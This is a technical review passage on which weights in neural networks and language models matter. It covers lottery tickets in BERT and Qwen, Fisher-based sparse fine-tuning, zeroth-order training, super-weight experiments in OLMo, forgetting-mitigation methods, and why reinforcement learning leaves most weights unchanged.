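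As a control, the researchers kept each mask but drew new random starting weights. The control networks became less accurate than the full network when 21.1% of the weights were left, while the real tickets did so only at 2.9%. With about 21% of the weights left, the real tickets also learned 2.5 times as fast as the controls. The pattern of connections therefore doesn't explain the result by itself. But in two of the three networks that classified small colour photographs, the control did well at moderate levels of pruning, so the pattern alone may help somewhat.

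A winning ticket doesn't reduce the computation needed for the first training run, because one has to train the full network to find it. Frankle and Carbin also conjectured that ordinary training works by finding and training such a subnetwork, but they presented this as an untested idea. Their experiments show that a ticket can be trained alone, but they don't show that the full network relies on it.

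The original procedure was less reliable in deeper networks, where it worked at higher learning rates only if the rate increased gradually at the start of training. Later work by Frankle and others found that it worked better to rewind the weights to values saved early in training instead of to their initial values, probably because the first training steps are unstable. During those steps, small differences, such as the order of the training examples, can lead a network to quite different solutions, and a mask from one solution may not suit another. Once training is more stable, the mask suits the saved weights. This weakens the original idea that a ticket succeeds because its random initial weights were lucky, since the rewound weights are already partly trained.

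### Tickets in language models

In 2020, a team that included Frankle and Carbin looked for lottery tickets in BERT, using the pretrained weights as the starting point and fine-tuning on various language tasks. Depending on the task, they could delete between 40% and 90% of the weights and still match the full model after fine-tuning. They didn't need to rewind the weights to a later point in training, presumably because pretraining had already taken the model past the unstable phase. These results are evidence that a subnetwork of a pretrained model can learn a new task, but not that the same subnetwork could have learned language from scratch.

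More recent work on large language models suggests that no particular set of weights is needed. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, trained small Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. They used random masks that let only 1% of the weights change. Nearly all of the 20 masks did as well as training every weight, or better, although any two had hardly any weights in common. Masks with as little as 0.05% of the weights often did nearly as well, but performance fell sharply at 0.01%.

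These are tickets only in a looser sense. Frankle and Carbin deleted the weights outside the mask, whereas Adewuyi and colleagues froze them at their pretrained values, so most of the model's computation still used them. The result shows that many different small sets are each enough to adjust a model that already has most of the skills it needs. The models had at most 1.5 billion weights, and training with masks collapsed more often than ordinary training.

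The researchers explain the result with the Fisher matrix. For one task, they estimate that only about 44 independent directions of change in the 490 million weights matter. If each direction involves many weights, almost any random set of moderate size can produce the necessary change. But performance fell sharply with 49,000 trainable weights, over a thousand times the estimated number of directions, so the estimate doesn't explain where the threshold lies. The argument also relies on no single weight dominating any of the important directions. That assumption may be reasonable for these models and tasks, but it would need checking in a model with a super weight.

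### Sufficient to learn or harmful to disturb

A lottery ticket is a set of weights that is sufficient to learn a task, while a set is sensitive if disturbing it harms a model that has already learned the task. A set can have either property without the other.

Suppose a network has two identical halves and answers correctly as long as one of them works. Each half can learn the task alone, so each is a lottery ticket. But zeroing either half does no harm, because the other still gives the right answer, so a test that identifies tickets only by the damage from removing them would miss both.

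Removing a super weight can ruin a model, but a model reduced to that one weight couldn't learn anything, unlike one reduced to a winning lottery ticket. The most important weights may be a poor choice for training even when all the others are kept and frozen. In OLMo-1B, training only the largest weights lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy to chance, while training the same number of random weights in the MLP down-projection matrices raised it slightly.

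The connection is closer for a model that still works after pruning without retraining. If deleting more weights never repaired damage, the remaining weights would have to include at least one from every set whose deletion breaks the model. Otherwise, pruning would have deleted one of those sets entirely and broken the model.

Retraining breaks this connection because the network can learn to work without a weight it used to depend on. OLMo-1B apparently did this in the informal experiment in *Superweight Surgery*.

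## Fine-tuning the sensitive weights, or protecting them

A small change to a sensitive weight has a large effect on a model's predictions. Training a few of these weights may therefore be enough to teach the model something new, but changing them may also destroy what it already does well. Some methods train the sensitive weights and others protect them, often using much the same scores to find them.

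### The FISH Mask

Fine-tuning normally changes every weight, so each fine-tuned version of a model needs its own full copy. To avoid this, Sung and colleagues select the weights with the highest Fisher information on the new task and train only those, using ordinary gradient descent. The selection, called a FISH Mask (Fisher-Induced Sparse uncHanging), stays fixed during training, in some runs for more than 100,000 steps.

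The large version of BERT matched full fine-tuning on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, when only 0.5% of its weights were trained for each task. This also worked better than training only the bias terms, the constants that some layers add to their outputs. Storing the 1.65 million changed values and their positions takes about 13 MB, at four bytes per value and four per position, compared with 1.3 GB for the whole model.

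The method needed a larger mask to train an image classifier from scratch than to fine-tune a pretrained model. This is unsurprising, because a pretrained model already has most of the skills a new task needs, while a randomly initialized network has none. High Fisher information also doesn't show whether a weight should increase or decrease, so training has to determine that.

### Training without backpropagation

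Fine-tuning usually takes far more memory than running a model, because the program must store slopes, the optimiser's running averages and the intermediate values of the backward pass. Zeroth-order optimisation needs none of these. It adds a small random change to the weights, measures the loss, subtracts the same change from the original weights, and measures the loss again. If $z$ is the list of random numbers and $\epsilon$ a small constant, the estimated gradient is

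$$\hat g = \frac{L(w+\epsilon z)-L(w-\epsilon z)}{2\epsilon}\,z.$$

If the loss fell in the direction $z$, the program moves the weights that way, and otherwise it moves them the opposite way. It can regenerate $z$ from a stored random seed instead of keeping $z$ in memory.

The estimate is right on average but very noisy. For small $\epsilon$ it equals $(z\cdot g)\,z$, where $g$ is the true gradient, and when $k$ weights are perturbed its expected squared length is $k+2$ times that of $g$. With billions of weights, almost all of each step is noise. Perturbing fewer weights reduces the noise but discards the gradient for the rest, so the best mask of a given size keeps the weights with the largest squared gradients, which are also those with the highest empirical Fisher values.

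Guo, Long and colleagues (2025) found in *Zeroth-Order Fine-Tuning of LLMs with Transferable Static Sparsity* that between 0.1% and 1% of the weights in each matrix of Llama-2-7B accounted for about half of the squared gradient. If 0.1% accounted for half, their bound on the number of steps would shrink 500-fold. The practical gain was much smaller. On Meta's OPT-13B, the best learning rate rose from $2\times10^{-7}$ to $5\times10^{-7}$, and the loss fell faster.

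They chose the mask once, from gradients on C4 web text, and reused it for every task. They kept the selected 0.1% of weights at 16 bits and rounded the rest to 4 bits. For Llama-2-7B, the rounded weights take about 3.4 GB, and the fine-tuning run fitted into 8 GB. The table shows average accuracy on eight language tasks. LoRA, a common method for fine-tuning with less memory, freezes a weight matrix and adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices to it.

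| Method | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 59.9% | 52.6% | 56.7% |
| Zeroth-order, all weights | 73.1% | 74.1% | 72.9% |
| Zeroth-order, LoRA on the 4-bit model | 71.2% | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Zeroth-order, sensitive 0.1% of the 4-bit model | 75.3% | 74.8% | 73.3% |
| Backpropagation with Adam, all weights | 82.3% | 82.3% | 76.5% |

Training the sensitive 0.1% of weights worked slightly better than training all of them by the same method, even though rounding had already reduced the model's precision. Backpropagation was still 3 to 7.5 points better, so the method is attractive mainly when memory is limited. On one task it needed 5.6 GB for OPT-6.7B, while Adam needed 12.5 GB for a model one-fifth the size, which scored slightly lower on average.

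The control runs are the best evidence that the choice of weights matters. Guo and colleagues also trained random weights, the largest weights, the smallest weights and a set chosen by a pruning score. When they trained 10% of Llama-2-7B's weights, every choice beat zeroth-order training of the full model. When they trained less than 1%, only training the sensitive weights maintained accuracy. Training the smallest weights also worked better than training the largest, which is relevant to another result that seems to contradict this one.

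### Training super weights

If removing a super weight can wreck a model, training super weights might be an efficient way to improve it. Subramanian and colleagues tested this in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. They trained chosen weights of OLMo-1B on 2,251 school science questions from ARC-Easy and froze all the others:

| Weights trained in OLMo-1B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
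| None | 60.65% |
| 100 "super weights" | 25.30% |
| 4,096 "super weights" | 26.30% |
| The same 4,096 and their neighbours in the matrix | 25.59% |
| 4,096 random weights in the down matrices | 64.18% |
| LoRA on the down matrices | 68.77% |

Guessing scores about 25%. The same collapse occurred in OLMo-7B. The gain from training random weights is less certain because it comes from a single run, but no plausible variation between runs would close a 38-point gap.

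Most of the trained weights are not known to be super weights. The paper's methods section describes choosing them by magnitude, but its discussion of limitations describes finding them through the activation spikes that Yu and colleagues used. The second description can't account for thousands of weights, since Yu's team listed only two super weights for this model. The experiment therefore mostly shows the effect of training the largest weights.

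The researchers argue that isolated changes break the structure around a weight, whereas LoRA changes a whole matrix in a coordinated way. But the random weights were also changed in isolation, and the model improved. The researchers therefore add a feedback loop, in which a large weight produces a large activation and a large slope, and so a large update. This doesn't fit their optimiser, AdamW, which divides each slope by its own recent typical size, so that every weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, however steep its slope.

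The relative size of the weight changes cannot be what ruins the model. Three passes through the questions in batches of 16 make about 420 steps, and at a learning rate of 0.0001 a weight can move by about 0.04 in total. The selected weights averaged 0.206 in size and changed by 8.2%, or roughly 0.017. They were about 58 times larger than their neighbours, so if a random weight moved as far, it changed by several times its own value.

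The inputs are a more likely cause of the collapse. Changing a weight by 0.01 changes the layer's output by 0.01 times the weight's input, and a few of the selected weights have enormous inputs. But large inputs can't fully explain the collapse either, because Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by factors of up to 3 with little harm. Training may also have been unstable, since the loss rose from 2 to 202 in one run that included neighbouring weights. Subramanian and colleagues used one learning rate throughout, so a lower one might have prevented the collapse.

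Their result is compatible with successful training of a sensitive 0.1% of weights, because the two experiments differ in almost every respect. Guo and colleagues chose weights by gradient, and their masks overlapped with the top gradients on the new tasks more than 20 times as much as magnitude-based masks did. They trained about 6.7 million weights instead of a few thousand, with a different optimiser and far smaller learning rates. Their mask may well include super weights, but each would have moved only slightly, along with millions of others. LoRA on OLMo's down matrices likewise changed the super weights together with the other weights in those matrices, and it gave the best result in the table.

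### Small weights with large gradients

The poor results from training large weights suggest training small ones instead. *GEM* (Gradient-to-Weight Ratio and Entropy-guided Masking, 2025) ranks weights by $\lvert g_i\rvert/\lvert w_i\rvert$, so the top-ranked weights are those that a training step would change most in proportion to their size. *GaLLoP* selects weights with large gradients on the new task and small pretrained values.

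Both rules treat magnitude in the opposite way from scores for deletion. For example, two weights of 0.01 and 1 might both have a slope of 0.1. Multiplying weight by slope gives 0.001 and 0.1, so a search for damaging deletions would pick the second weight. Dividing slope by weight gives 10 and 0.1, so GEM would train the first.

The reason a weight's size should matter is less obvious for training than for deletion. A step of 0.001 has the same effect on a layer's output whether the weight was 0.01 or 1, so a small weight with large inputs is no safer to change than a large weight with the same inputs. The case for these methods has to rest on experimental evidence, such as the finding that tuning small weights worked better than tuning large ones in zeroth-order training. Like a Fisher score, the ratio also changes when the weights are rescaled in a way that leaves the model's behaviour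 the same.

### Penalties for changing important weights

Networks that learn a new task often lose older abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In 2017, James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed Elastic Weight Consolidation, which uses Fisher information to limit it. After a network has learned a first task, the method stores its weights $w^{\text{old}}$ and their Fisher scores on that task. While training on the next task, it minimises

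$$L_{\text{new}}(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_{ii}\,(w_i-w_i^{\text{old}})^2.$$

The sum, with its factor of one half, is the diagonal estimate of how far the network's predictions on the old task have moved. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much that movement counts against progress on the new task.

The penalty pulls each weight back towards its old value, and pulls harder where the Fisher score is higher. Suppose a weight starts at 1 and the new task's loss is $\tfrac12(w-2)^2$, which pulls it towards 2. If $\lambda F_{ii}=9$, the weight settles at 1.1. If $\lambda F_{ii}=0.1$, it settles at 1.91. No weight is frozen, so the method needs no cut-off between important and unimportant weights. But the method has to store two extra numbers per weight, and its quadratic estimate becomes less reliable the further the weights move.

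### Freezing the weights with the highest scores

Model-Dowser (Hwang et al., 2026) uses a mask instead of a penalty. It freezes the high-scoring weights and trains only the lowest-scoring share of each layer. Its score is closer to the effect of deleting a weight than to Fisher information.

The researchers fine-tuned NVILA-Lite-2B, a model that answers questions about images, on a set of pictures called ImageNet-R. They then measured its average accuracy on six older benchmarks:

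| Share of weights trained | Chosen at random | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 62.3% |
| 10% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| 25% | 49.0% | 53.0% |
| 50% | 39.2% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 25.6% | 35.5% |
| 90% | 20.4% | 24.9% |
| All | 13.8% | 13.8% |

Accuracy on the new task was between 90% and 93% in every trained version. Choosing low-scoring weights helped at every size of trained set, most clearly when 50% to 75% of the weights were trained. When only 10% were trained, nearly all of the benefit came from training so few weights, and choosing them by score added only about two points.

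In the row for 90%, the method froze the top-scoring tenth of the weights, and the model still lost most of its accuracy. This contradicts Hwang and colleagues' suggestion that a model stays robust as long as its most critical weights are protected. The old abilities evidently also depend on many weights with middling scores, or on the combined effect of many small changes.

Training fewer weights also complicates the comparison with SPIDER, a rival method that chooses weights during training. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, a larger image model, Model-Dowser averaged 57.4% on the older benchmarks and SPIDER 48.4%, with similar accuracy on the new task. But SPIDER trained half of the weights and Model-Dowser a tenth. In the table above, training a tenth of the weights instead of half adds 15 points even when the weights are chosen at random.

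### Training the most sensitive layers

In October 2026, Pang and colleagues proposed training the layers most sensitive to the new task and freezing the rest, which seems to be the opposite of Model-Dowser's approach. They found that this made a model forget less.

The two approaches can be reconciled because they measure sensitivity on different text. Suppose that training has to lower the new task's loss by a small amount $\Delta$ and changes only one weight, whose slope on that task is $g$. The weight must move by $\Delta/g$. If its Fisher score on older tasks is $F^{\text{old}}$, the change in the old predictions is about

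$$\frac12 F^{\text{old}}\left(\frac{\Delta}{g}\right)^2.$$

A steep slope on the new task reduces the damage, because a smaller step is enough. With $\Delta=0.1$, a weight with a slope of 10 and an old score of 50 causes a divergence of 0.0025, while a weight with a slope of 1 and an old score of 2 causes 0.01. The first weight is therefore the better one to train, even though it is more sensitive on old text, but it would be the worse one if its old score were 500. The damage depends on the ratio between the two kinds of sensitivity, so a mask computed on only one of them leaves out half of that ratio. This applies to zeroth-order training too. Its C4 mask selects weights that matter for general text, and the accuracies in the table above only measure the tasks the model trained on.

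Computing Fisher scores takes a backward pass, so Pang and colleagues use a cheaper substitute. They compare the vector entering a layer with the vector leaving it, at the last token of the prompt, and take the cosine of the angle between them. Layers that turn the vector more tend to have higher Fisher scores, with rank correlations between −0.76 and −0.91. The method puts LoRA only into layers where the cosine is below 0.85. The table shows average accuracy on mathematics, the new task, and then on commonsense questions:

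| Model | Before training | LoRA in all layers | LoRA with Elastic Weight Consolidation | LoRA in selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.6 / 33.4 | 51.8 / 25.8 | 51.9 / 27.5 | 52.2 / 31.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.0 / 59.1 | 65.8 / 43.8 | 65.2 / 50.9 | 66.9 / 58.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.3 / 32.0 | 64.0 / 25.4 | 62.5 / 29.1 | 64.8 / 34.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.1 / 64.4 | 55.4 / 37.0 | 55.1 / 39.9 | 56.2 / 46.2 |

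Training only the selected layers made little difference to mathematics results but preserved 6 to 14 points of commonsense accuracy. Training fewer layers explains only part of this benefit. On Llama-3.2-1B, commonsense accuracy was 31.8% after training the selected layers and 27.1% after training the same number of randomly chosen layers.

The commonsense scores probably also depend on whether a model answers in the expected form. Llama-3-8B started at 32.0%, close to guessing and far below the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. After LoRA training on programming problems, it scored 61.7%. The training is unlikely to have taught it that much about everyday life, and more likely changed how it answered. Some of the apparent forgetting after mathematics training may likewise be a failure to answer in the expected form.

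### Which weights reinforcement learning changes

In all these methods, a researcher decides which weights may change. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, seems to leave most weights unchanged even without a mask. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after this training and found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights differed by at most 0.00001. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy given answers, only 6–15% of the weights stayed within that limit.

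The changed weights were spread over nearly all matrices. The researchers think most weights stayed the same mainly because the model was trained on text to which it already assigned a high probability, which requires little change. Supervised training on such text also left most weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar text changed over 90% of them.

They then repeated the training from the start but changed only the weights in the final subnetwork. Average scores rose slightly, from 40.3% to 41.9% with one algorithm and from 69.8% to 72.2% with another, PRIME. The paper describes the resulting models as nearly identical to the fully trained ones, since 94.0% of the weights matched with the first algorithm and 90.5% with PRIME. But the weights outside the subnetwork were bound to match. In the PRIME experiment the subnetwork held about 20% of the weights, so a mismatch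 of 9.5% means that nearly half of the trained weights ended at different values. The experiment also didn't test a randomly chosen set of weights of the same size, and Adewuyi and colleagues later found that training a random 1% of the weights was usually enough for this kind of training.

Later papers attribute much of the sparsity to rounding. Most models store weights in bfloat16, a two-byte format. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that a change to a weight $w$ is lost in this format if it is smaller than about $\lvert w\rvert/256$. A change of 0.00002 alters a stored weight of 0.001 but not one of 0.02. Reinforcement learning uses low learning rates, so most changes stay below the threshold. The paper also cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which training entirely at 32 bits removed the sparsity.

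Rounding could also explain why separate runs change many of the same weights. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 60% of the weights changed in one run also changed in another with a different random seed, compared with 37% expected by chance. Both runs start from the same model, so changes show up in the same small weights both times. A fairer baseline would draw random weights of matching magnitude. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the updates of two such models are nearly at right angles within each layer, so the two runs moved the weights in largely unrelated directions.

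*The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding reveals an existing preference rather than causing it, because the optimiser stores its own values at 32 bits. As evidence, it reports that reinforcement learning changes "principal weights", those that are largest once a matrix has been reduced to its strongest directions, less often than chance would predict. The effect became stronger when the researchers left out small principal weights. But rounding would also strengthen the effect, since it hides changes in large weights most, so this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

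Engineers can use the sparsity whatever its cause. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) sends only the changed weights between machines, which cuts communication about a hundredfold. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) instead treats the updates lost to rounding as a fault and proposes a fix.

None of this shows that the changed weights are the sensitive ones, and indirect evidence suggests that many are not. A change is visible if it is large relative to the weight, even if it has little effect on the output. With plain gradient descent, a single step is visible when the learning rate times $\lvert g_i\rvert/\lvert w_i\rvert$ exceeds about 1/256, so rounding selects weights by the same ratio as GEM. With AdamW, the link between visible changes and the gradient is even weaker. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026), by the group that first reported the sparsity, suggests that AdamW changes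 more weights than plain gradient descent because it enlarges the steps of weights with small gradients. Normalisation weights are a clear case where change and sensitivity don't match, since resetting one of them ruined LLaMA-2-13B, yet reinforcement learning hardly changes them.
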